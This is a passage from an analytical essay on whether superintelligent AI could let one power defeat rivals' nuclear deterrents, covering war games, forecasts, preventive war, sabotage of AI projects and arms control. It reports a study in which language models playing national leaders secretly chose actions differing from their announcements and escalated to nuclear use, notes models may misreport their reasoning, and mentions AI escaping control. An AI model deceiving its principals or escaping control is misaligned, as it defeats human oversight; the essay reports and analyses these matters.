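### Near-equals and one-sided leads

Most wars are between opponents with similar technology, so they are poor tests of what happens when one side is far ahead. Scharre cites a study by the political scientist Stephen Biddle, which found an average gap of less than three years between the two sides' military technology in land wars from 1956 to 1992. Aschenbrenner predicts the effects of a gap of twenty years or more.

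In Ukraine, each side's improvements tend to cancel the other's. Russia began using fibre-optic drones in large numbers in 2024, and Ukraine had its own within months. A stalemate is therefore roughly what one should expect, and it doesn't show that drones always help the defender. Neither army can mass its soldiers, because the other's drones would find them. If only one army had drones, only its enemy would have to live in a kill zone. The army with drones could gather its tanks in safety and use the drones to clear a path for them.

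Something like this happened in 2020, when Azerbaijan fought Armenian forces over the region of Nagorno-Karabakh. Azerbaijan had Turkish and Israeli drones, while its opponents had little that could match them or shoot them down. The drones destroyed air defences, artillery and tanks, and Azerbaijan won in 44 days. In 2023 it took the rest of the region in about a day. The gap between the two sides was much smaller than the one Aschenbrenner predicts, but the result was far more decisive than anything drones have achieved in Ukraine since 2022.

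Azerbaijan still relied mainly on people, not autonomous weapons, to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. People flew most of the drones, and infantry climbed wooded hills to capture the key town of Shusha. Armenia had no nuclear weapons, and its nuclear-armed ally, Russia, did not regard the region as covered by their defence treaty. Azerbaijan also never had to control a hostile population, because nearly all of the roughly 100,000 Armenians who remained in 2023 fled within days.

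## War games and expert forecasts

No government has yet had to decide what to do with a weapon that might disable a rival's nuclear forces, or how to respond to a rival that has one, but researchers can put people in that position in a game. Strategists have long used games partly because, as an article in War on the Rocks notes, there have been no nuclear wars between states to observe. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution told The Record that her games are more like a National Security Council meeting than miniature tanks on a map, with players arguing about what to do in a crisis.

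### A weapon against the launch order

The game most directly relevant to the impunity claim is about hacking. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports results from 580 players in 115 teams, who took part at universities, military colleges and an American weapons laboratory, and online. About a quarter had government experience, 16 per cent called themselves nuclear experts, and some were students.

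Each team acted as the cabinet of a country with an equally strong, nuclear-armed neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour seized a border region. In the second, it invaded the rest of the country and considered using nuclear weapons first. Some teams learned that they had a cyberweapon that was very likely to stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons. Some learned that the neighbour had the same weapon against them. Others learned both or neither.

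No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only 9 per cent did in the second. All of those had the cyberweapon:

| What the team was told (second scenario) | Teams that used the cyberweapon | Teams that used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| We can disable their launches; ours are safe | 82% | 21% |
| Each side can disable the other's launches | 92% | 11% |
| They can disable our launches | not given one | 0% |
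| Neither side can | not given one | 0% |

In the second scenario, about half the players in the third group said their vulnerability made them more cautious about nuclear weapons, though many strategists had expected the frightened teams to strike first. Some players doubted that their weapons would fire at all. Such doubt would help a conqueror, since a country that distrusts its own deterrent may hesitate to use it.

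Other vulnerable teams gave junior commanders permission to launch or handed the decision to a machine, which a conqueror would like much less. One planned to announce that every nuclear site, submarines included, would retaliate automatically if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. The second condition would cover a conquest by drones, which Perimeter and the British letters may not. But a submarine crew or a computer would have to decide when the war was lost, and could very easily get it wrong.

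The cyberweapon made the teams that had it bolder. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote plans to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of them included a cyberattack on its command network. Nineteen combined that with other attacks, such as air strikes. Unlike the sceptical president Lalwani imagined, these players mostly believed what they read about their cyberweapon. Their trust was partly understandable, because players normally believe the information organisers give them. But just over 30 per cent of the teams that had no such weapon also included one in their plans, which looks like overconfidence.

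Few teams took part. If the four groups were about the same size, 21 per cent is roughly six teams, so the gap between 21 and 11 per cent could easily be chance. No opponent reacted to the teams' plans, and nobody told the teams how their plans had turned out. The researchers also made the cyberweapon more powerful than they thought a real one was likely to be, to see whether even an extreme case would change behaviour. The game is decent evidence of what people do when they believe such a weapon would work. It can't show whether the weapon would work, because the organisers told the players that it probably would.

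Schneider's 2026 follow-up, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that sending all orders through a few central points in the command network makes an attack on those points more tempting and deliberate nuclear escalation more likely. The restraint in the game may not carry over to a country with such a network.

### Language models as national leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London used language models instead of human players. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear superpowers, one with better technology and the other with stronger conventional forces. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

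On every turn, both models announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the software replaced a choice with a more violent one to imitate an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew.

Reports of the experiment have said that the models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. The figure needs some care. Payne gives 95 per cent as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, which include alerts and posturing and need not involve firing anything. He counts use separately, by model:

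| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike, or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself, so these percentages mean that 32 of the 42 players used tactical weapons. At least one side must then have used them in 16 or more of the 21 games. The share of games with tactical use could be 95 per cent, but even the minimum of 76 per cent is very high. All-out war happened only three times, and two of those were accidents that escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choices.

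No model made a concession, although eight of the 30 options were concessions. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline, but in all of its games with one. In one game with a deadline, Gemini predicted on the last turn that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional forces, "fearing my 95% nuclear superiority", but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign. A human conqueror could make the same mistake about a government that had always backed down before.

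Comparing these results with the 9 per cent in Schneider's game doesn't show that machines are more warlike than people, because the two games were too different. Payne's game had an opponent, a winner and up to 40 turns in which to escalate. A fairer comparison comes from an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, which Payne cites. They gave language models and national security experts the same US–China crisis, and the models were significantly more aggressive.

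The models also had no cities to lose, and may have treated surrender as merely losing a game. War on the Rocks adds that their answers depend on the wording of the prompt and that they may misreport their own reasoning. Twenty-one games among three models vary much less than 21 games among different people would. Payne's results are therefore poor evidence of whether a human government would retaliate against an invasion. They matter mostly for governments that might take advice from such models in a crisis, and newer models may behave differently.

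### RAND's games about AGI

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of crisis simulations and published results from some of them in reports titled *Infinite Potential*. The most relevant scenario is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). Players advised an American president who had just learned that China was spending $200 billion to reach AGI within a year. Later in the game, an American company said it had reached AGI and asked for government help.

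The players disagreed mainly about whether getting AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. Players who expected one wanted more aggressive action, even if it made relations with China less stable, while those who worried more about AI escaping control leaned towards an understanding with China. Nobody in the game knew whether the company's claim was true, and players wanted the government to have a way to check.

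RAND has also reported on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) and ten runs, with 119 participants, of a scenario about an AI-designed virus (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). The games provide evidence about how officials might argue over an AI lead before anyone had turned it into a weapon, but none of the three scenarios is built around a drone army or a threat to a nuclear arsenal.

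*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games, played over four years, of an exercise called Intelligence Rising. It found that races between AI developers were destabilising and that cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. The paper is useful for suggesting scenarios, but it is weak evidence of whether they are realistic, because it relies on the observations and memories of the people who ran the games, who also helped decide how AI would develop in them.

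### What experts expected in 2017

Experts can also simply be asked. In May and June 2017 RAND held three workshops on how AI might affect nuclear war by 2040, with 16, 19 and 15 participants. They included AI researchers, nuclear weapons experts and government officials. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, sorted their opinions into three camps:

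- **Complacents** thought the tasks that would upset the nuclear balance were too hard for AI. It would lack data, and it would not be able to tell real launchers from decoys.
- **Alarmists** thought AI would make existing forces vulnerable, or would frighten governments into thinking so. Many would not let an algorithm near any nuclear decision.
- **Subversionists** thought an enemy could always trick or hack the AI. This might protect a country's missiles, or it might let an attacker blind a warning system.

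In the second workshop, smaller groups discussed whether AI could track an enemy's retaliatory forces. A group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that it could. A group that included a prominent expert on generative AI disagreed, arguing that machine learning was too easy to fool. The Complacents also tended to be technologists, so in 2017 the people who knew most about AI often expected less of it than others did.

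The workshops left out superintelligence. Most AI experts did not consider it imminent or inevitable, and Geist and Lohn thought it would change the world so much that nuclear strategy would hardly matter. This omission now looks like the biggest gap in the exercise. The Complacents were also too pessimistic about AI's ability to handle broad, badly defined problems, though their point about missing data has held up better. Geist has since developed the Subversionists' case into his argument that AI helps those who hide.

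Participants agreed that the most dangerous time would come just after AI made something new possible, when people trusted it before they understood its faults. The false report about the Chinese ship is a fairly good example.

### A date for AI and a date for a weapon

In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on November 10 that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

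They changed their minds because of an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR thought Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months earlier than *AI 2027* forecast. METR would not be surprised if the overall speed-up were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The same calculation would put AI's contribution between about 1.2 and 2.4, so the 1.7 figure depends heavily on a rough estimate of one company's progress.

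The team's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. In January it expected AI to write code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, which cites The Guardian. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's own date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August he gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The milestones differ, but anyone who had planned around the January forecast would have had to start again by the end of the year. The forecasts changed in response to evidence.

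None of these dates is a date for a weapon. An AI that can replace the staff of an AI company has been tested mostly on work that happens inside computers. How long a weapon would take after that depends a great deal on which weapon it is:

- **Cyberweapons** need no factory, so they could follow within weeks or months, if an attacker was willing to rely on them untested.
- **Drones** depend on factories, so the delay might be a few years, or less if robots could build more factories quickly.
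- **New submarine sensors** would have to go to sea, in different waters and seasons, before a navy knew how often they failed.
- **Orbital interceptors** would take a decade or more by the American Physical Society group's estimate. If superintelligence arrived at the end of 2027 and halved that, they would be ready around the end of 2032.

The 2017 participants made a similar distinction. They assumed armies in their scenarios would still have weapons much like those then in development, because military purchasing is slower than AI research. Aschenbrenner would reply that superintelligence would also speed up purchasing and construction. It probably would, but the forecasts cover progress in AI research and don't estimate how much faster a shipyard or a test range would become.

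### Why the specialists disagree

Experts from AI mostly start with the speed of research, while experts from nuclear policy mostly start with the obstacles an attacker would face. Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Kokotajlo see AI systems improving quickly and ask what millions of them could invent. Among the nuclear specialists, Stefanick looks at how sound travels through water, Winter-Levy at what leaders will risk, and Grego at how many interceptors are out of range. Nuclear specialists also know that secrecy hides much of what an attacker would need to know.

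Quite a few experts depart from the views common in their field. The nuclear scholars Lieber and Press think arsenals are becoming much easier to destroy, a view they reached without assuming superintelligence. The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that AI will speed up science as much as its makers hope. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, told The Guardian that people were starting to realise how much real-world inertia would delay change.

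Stefanick and Aschenbrenner disagree partly because they start from different assumptions. Stefanick assumes that the main powers will advance roughly in parallel, while Aschenbrenner assumes that one will pull decades ahead, so each could be right about the case he considers.

The nuclear specialists of 2017 underestimated AI, as others did, and arguments that treat it as a somewhat better image classifier are now badly out of date. AI forecasters have a much shorter record on weapons than on software, and earlier predictions that technology would make nuclear missiles obsolete have failed. The two groups most need to agree on how quickly very good research could produce a sensor or an interceptor that works against an enemy trying to defeat it, and hardly anyone has experience of that.

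No published survey seems to cover AI and nuclear experts' views on whether AI will destroy second-strike capability. The closest substitutes are the 2017 workshops, which had at most 50 participants and took no representative vote, and the OpenAI team's interviews, in which nobody was confident of predicting AI's effect on security. A useful survey would have to specify the country and the date rather than cover "nuclear deterrence" in a single question, because an expert could reasonably think that North Korea's arsenal will be vulnerable by 2035 and that Russia's won't be.

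## How rivals would act before such a weapon existed

Governments will have to respond to the race for superintelligence before experts agree on what superintelligence could do to a nuclear arsenal. Nobody can inspect a weapon that doesn't exist yet, so a rival's leaders will act on a guess about what it could do. If they believe they are about to become defenceless, they may take drastic action even if the weapon would never have worked.

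Karl Mueller of RAND thinks the risk of war depends less on how close AGI really is than on how close leaders think it is and what they expect it to do. His essay appears in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House.

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues in the same collection that AGI won't make a disarming first strike reliable, because thousands of steps that nobody can test would all have to go right. Even if Fearon is right, he might not persuade a general who believes Aschenbrenner. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, warns in his essay that a state that expected to lose its deterrent might feel it had to strike first.

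### Fighting now to avoid losing later

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* applies the idea to AI. If the United States or China thought the other was on the verge of superintelligence, it might fear subjugation, and great powers with such fears have sometimes lashed out.

The two sides could try to make a deal instead, but they might fail because the rising state can't credibly promise to behave well once it is strong enough to break the promise. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains this problem.

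In a simple example, countries A and B each hold 50 of 100 units of territory and influence. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of taking everything and would lose 20 in the fighting, so each would expect to end up with 30 on average. A is about to build a superweapon, after which B would lose any war and A could take all 100. To avoid a war now, A promises to keep only 60 and leave B with 40, which is better for both than fighting. But B has no way to enforce the promise later. Even if A's present leaders mean to keep it, their successors may not. If B expects to end up with nothing, it does better by fighting now, when it can still expect 30.

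Nuclear weapons make fighting much more dangerous, and B can't be sure that the superweapon will ever appear. Suppose that a nuclear exchange would cost B 1,000, that conquest by A would cost it 300, and that B would keep its present 50 if A never got the weapon:

| Chance, in B's opinion, that A will get the weapon | What waiting is worth to B | Nuclear risk below which attacking looks better |
|---|---|---|
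| 0% | 50 | none; waiting is always better |
| 10% | 15 | 1.5% |
| 25% | −38 | 6.6% |
| 50% | −125 | 15% |
| 90% | −265 | 29% |

The first column shows only what B believes, so the results would be the same even if A had no weapons programme. If B thinks the chances are even, it would accept a risk of nearly one in six. But the example makes attacking look better than it is, because it assumes a war would end A's programme. If A could rebuild its data centres in two years, B would face the same choice again with an angrier opponent.

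Real leaders may be much more reluctant to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that a race could end in defeat, war or the loss of human control over AI, but gives several reasons to doubt that it would lead to preventive war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine either the United States or China bombing a nuclear-armed country over something as harmless-looking as a data centre.

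History mostly supports the view that rivals would hold back from attacking. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but none of the countries attacked had a nuclear weapon. American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and didn't do it, just as they had held back from attacking the Soviet Union during the American nuclear monopoly. Rendall and colleagues, however, point to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war to keep Soviet missiles out of Cuba. They think leaders might take such a risk again if a rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself.

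Mueller adds that China might not want to stop an American project. It could let the Americans do the expensive work, steal the results and try to put them to better use.

A planned, all-out war to prevent superintelligence therefore looks unlikely. A crisis that starts over something else is easier to imagine, probably over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Fearon expects the main danger to come from such a crisis, in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Either side could then have reason to strike first, even if it doubted that the strike would work perfectly, because it thought that going second would be worse.

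### Seeing it coming

On 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy and Lalwani's doubts about a disarming strike depended on rivals adapting about as quickly as AI improves, which would let them keep their weapons safe. Lalwani said that a very fast take-off could really change the calculation.

How much time a rival has to respond also depends on when it notices the project. Suppose one country needs three years to build a network of undersea sensors, and its rival needs four years to make its submarines safe from them. The submarines would be vulnerable for one year if the rival noticed the first ships laying cable, but for four years if it learned about the network only when it was finished.

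This is why it is important to distinguish, as Winter-Levy does, between hidden gains, such as better software for analysing intelligence, and visible ones, such as factories and sensor networks.

Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, gives a civilian example of what such software can do. American car insurers offer a discount to customers who install a phone app that tracks their speed, routes, braking and turning. The insurer can then work out whether a parent or a teenager is driving, and how someone's driving changes after two hours in a pub. Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, thinks AI can track missiles, submarines and leaders in a similar way by combining phone data, hacked networks, drones and sensors in space. A careful missile crew would not carry phones, but their families, their suppliers and the drivers stuck behind them do.

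A country's hidden military gains leave its rivals no time to adapt, but also no obvious moment to attack. However, a country can't prove that it hasn't made such gains. China could count American interceptors in orbit, but it would have to guess how good American image analysis was, and a cautious planner would guess high.

Bracken also thinks that no technological advantage lasts very long, because others copy it or find a counter. That should comfort a country that is behind, since it only has to hold out for a while. But it also gives the country that is ahead a reason to use its advantage before it disappears.

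In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks the worst danger is a long period in which nobody knows who has what, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Brundage disagrees, arguing that speed makes everyone cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument seems to depend much more on transparency than on speed, and a race gives both sides a strong reason to keep secrets.

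### More warheads and faster launches

A country worried about its deterrent can build more warheads. If an attack would destroy 95 per cent of an arsenal, a country with 600 warheads would keep 30 and a country with 1,500 would keep 75. New hiding places may help more. Fearon passes on a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, where enemy submarines couldn't follow them. This would work much better in Baikal, which is more than 1,600 metres deep, than in Qinghai, which is about 30 metres deep.

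*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the more confidence a state has in its second strike, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways, such as fully automating its early warning. This is another reason to want every nuclear power to feel secure. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it was a malfunction. A state that thought it could lose its arsenal within minutes might not want to wait for a person to make that judgment.

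When one side enlarges its arsenal, the other can't be sure why, because a warhead accurate enough to hit a silo in retaliation could also hit one in a first strike. Each side may then build more in response to the other, and both may spend heavily without feeling safer.

Launch on warning costs less, but it protects silos by reducing the time available to check whether an attack is real. If it added half a percentage point a year to the chance of a mistaken launch, the added risk over twenty years would be almost 10 per cent. That could easily exceed the risk of the disarming strike it was meant to prevent. Machine warfare would make launch on warning more tempting, because a government that could lose its army in an afternoon might not trust itself to decide in time. A country with a choice would do much better to make its weapons hard to find than to rely on launching them quickly.

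### Sabotaging the rival's AI

Rivals could also attack the AI before it designs any weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already restrains the leading powers, since any country that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence can expect others to disable its project. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction.

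"Superintelligence Strategy" describes increasingly serious measures a rival could take. The rival would start by spying on the developers. It might then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then bomb the data centre. Beyond that, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

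Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a country could protect itself. A data centre above ground can't survive hypersonic missiles, and one underground would take three to five times as long to build, giving rivals years to sabotage it. To keep the standoff stable, they want countries to put large data centres far from cities, agree on what each step of the ladder means, and let inspectors, perhaps AI ones, distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot.

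The proposal is weaker than nuclear deterrence. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but a bid for superintelligence looks like the ordinary business of an AI company until quite late. A rival that strikes early may start a war over a commercial product, but if it waits, the developers may already have copied the model to other sites. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend cyberattacks that leave few signs, on the grounds that training runs often go wrong anyway. Such attacks would avoid a diplomatic row, but a country that thinks its training run failed by accident will not learn from the failure that rivals are willing to stop it.

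Mueller points out that defences discourage an attack only if attempting it takes some effort or risk. If hacking a rival's training run is easy and hard to trace, a state will keep trying even with a tiny chance of success. He and two RAND colleagues have also argued that a country that is behind may welcome an exchange in which both sides lose their best AI, because it has less to lose. MAIM could still delay superintelligence for a while, but the delay would probably come with constant hidden attacks between nuclear powers, any of which might cause more damage than intended.

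### Declining to race

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions behind racing to build superintelligence but argue that they are reasons not to race. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments know this. If so, an American project would give China a very strong reason to attack. A superintelligence that escaped control could overpower the country that built it. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could use it to take over the United States.

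Spying makes the race even less attractive. If China can steal the research, the United States spends heavily and gains little or no lead. Otherwise, force may be China's only way to keep up.

Katzke and Futerman use a simple game to show why restraint could work. Each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma because a country wants to race only if it expects the other to race. With these numbers, a country should hold back as long as it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same.

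The result depends heavily on the 2 points for racing alone. Aschenbrenner would presumably put that number much higher, since he expects the winner to be able to dominate everyone else. If it were 9, a country would hold back only if it saw at least an even chance that its rival would too. If it were more than 10, each country would race whatever the other did.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also argues for restraint, but using a game less favourable to it. Each country gets 3 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Racing therefore scores higher whatever the rival does, so the paper's case for holding back depends on one country's restraint changing the other's behaviour.

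By their numbers, holding back is the better choice only if it makes the rival at least 33 percentage points more likely to hold back too. They chose the numbers only to rank the outcomes, so the exact figure means little. But it suggests that a unilateral gesture would not be enough, whereas an agreement with inspections might be. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of interactions between the United States and China, which is more realistic than a single choice because each country can respond to what the other has just done.

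All of these games treat countries as the players. In the United States, however, private companies are doing most of the racing, and they compete with each other at least as much as with China. The US government would have to restrain these companies before it could offer China any restraint.

### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller propose a rideout strategy, which RAND published in April 2026. The United States would rely on a resilient AI industry and on countermeasures to avoid strategic disaster whichever way the race went. It would keep as many options open as it could, and would no longer treat the race as something it has to win or slow down.

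The strategy could reduce the danger of preventive war by reducing the harm of coming second. In the example of countries A and B, B put the harm of being at A's mercy at 300. If B thought there was an even chance of A getting the weapon, it would attack at any nuclear risk below 15 per cent. If better defences reduced the harm to 50, B would attack only at a risk below 3 per cent.

Mueller's essay acknowledges that resilience is hard to achieve. A country has to pay for most of it in advance, an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected, and companies may refuse to become less efficient for the sake of national security. Speed is a more basic difficulty, because if one country's AI improved so quickly that new weapons appeared every few months, a defence ministry could be preparing for the wrong ones. The strategy also does little about the loss of human control, because the race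 would continue at whatever pace the companies chose.

Still, many of these measures would be worth taking anyway. Protecting data centres and dispersing important equipment don't threaten anyone, and Mueller notes that learning to trace secret attacks doesn't either. His simplest advice is that the leading country should not exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. He concedes that AI companies have a strong incentive to ignore this because they need investors.

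### Winning with a lead to spare

Aschenbrenner thinks the United States should race because superintelligence is dangerous. If the country had a "healthy lead", it could use part of that lead to work on safety at the most dangerous stage without falling behind China, and then use its position to set up an international safety regime. Amodei recommended something similar in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which a coalition of democracies would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

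The case for the plan is strongest if China will race no matter what. A country with a two-year lead can stop for six months to fix a problem without falling behind a reckless rival. Even Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether a country should hold back if it is certain that its rival won't.

But the United States would need a large lead to have time for safety, and a lead that large would alarm China. Katzke and Futerman think China would leave an American project alone in only three situations. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing. It might not know how far the Americans had got, but a project of that size would be very hard to hide. Or it might expect to win, which would mean that the race was close and the United States had no time to spare for safety.

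Theft could also remove the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security whose top level would stop the best-resourced spies, and say that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. Rendall and colleagues add that the plan needs a government willing to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration is interested. They also worry that sole control of superintelligence might produce an American dictator.

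### Treaties

Countries could also agree not to build the systems their rivals fear most. The precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other's missiles. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

Orbital interceptors would be the easiest to limit, because nobody can hide thousands of satellites, though inspectors might need to examine some before launch. The difficulty is political, because the United States would have to give up the orbiting part of Golden Dome and would want something substantial in return.

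Satellites that track missile launchers are harder to restrict, since the same radar can map floods or count ships. A ban on attacking satellites would protect the ones that provide early warning, but also the ones that track launchers. Shooting down the launcher-tracking satellites is one way a weaker country could save its missiles in a crisis.

Computing power is the most direct target, because limiting it could slow the development of superintelligence itself. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to know where every high-end AI chip is, with the help of location-reporting features built into the chips, though their main aim is to keep the chips from terrorists and rogue states. Brundage wants common safety standards that outsiders can check, with trade penalties for countries that break them.

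Experts disagree about whether inspectors could enforce such a limit. Katzke and Futerman think they could, because a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI and would not be part of the wider economy. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two political scientists who wrote for the RAND collection, argue that military and civilian AI are so similar and mixed together that inspectors would need to see a country's military and economic secrets. Their view seems closer to the truth, since the companies with the most advanced models also sell them to the public. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a "cartel" that makes military AI recognisable, for instance by running it on distinct hardware.

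Even a well-enforced treaty limiting chips might only delay superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build it on widely available hardware. The delay could still be valuable if countries used it to protect their arsenals or do safety research together.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached a more modest agreement that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons, though it still lacks the agreed rules that Kimball wants. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous weapons, modelled on the Cold War one for incidents at sea. Neither would stop anyone from building a superweapon, but both could make a malfunctioning drone less likely to start a war.

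### What the nuclear powers are doing now

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspections stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe them for another year if the United States did the same, but the two countries had made no formal agreement by the time the treaty expired.

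Both countries have more than a thousand warheads in storage and could load many of them onto missiles already in service. This would be hard to detect without inspections, because a missile with three warheads looks much like the same missile with one.

All three of the largest nuclear powers are also building new weapons. The table separates the reasons their officials have given from the ones that outsiders infer:

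| Country | What it is doing | Official reason | Inferred reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Developing Poseidon and Burevestnik; replacing Soviet-era missiles | American missile defence, and the American withdrawal from the 1972 treaty | To be sure of retaliating after any future first strike |
| China | Expanding from about 350 warheads in 2021 to 620 in January 2026; building more than 300 silos | To keep its forces at the minimum that national security requires | Fear of an American first strike; a freer hand over Taiwan |
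| United States | Replacing its land-based missiles, submarines and bombers; building Golden Dome | Ageing weapons, and threats from Russia, China and others | Damage limitation |

The only evidence for the official reasons is that officials have stated them, and governments don't always tell the truth about their weapons. China's stated reason is so vague that it could justify almost any number of warheads.

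AI is not among these reasons, and the timing suggests it was not a hidden reason either, at least at the start. Putin announced Poseidon and Burevestnik in 2018. Researchers found China's new silo fields in satellite pictures in 2021, and the United States planned most of its replacements in the 2010s. All this came before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made governments take AI much more seriously. Fear of AI could still affect how large the programmes become.

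When officials do discuss AI and nuclear weapons together, they mostly promise that people will stay in charge, as the Pentagon did in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. American leaders talk much more competitively about AI itself. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", although his administration has let Nvidia sell some powerful chips to China. They find that China does not obviously talk or act as if it is racing to superintelligence, at least in public, but think it might start racing if it becomes convinced that the Americans are.

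The claim that nuclear powers are already arming themselves against AI is so far a weak inference. But Russia and China have both openly objected to American missile defence. If AI made interceptors much cheaper, both countries would have more reason to expand their arsenals, and their officials could explain the decision without mentioning AI.
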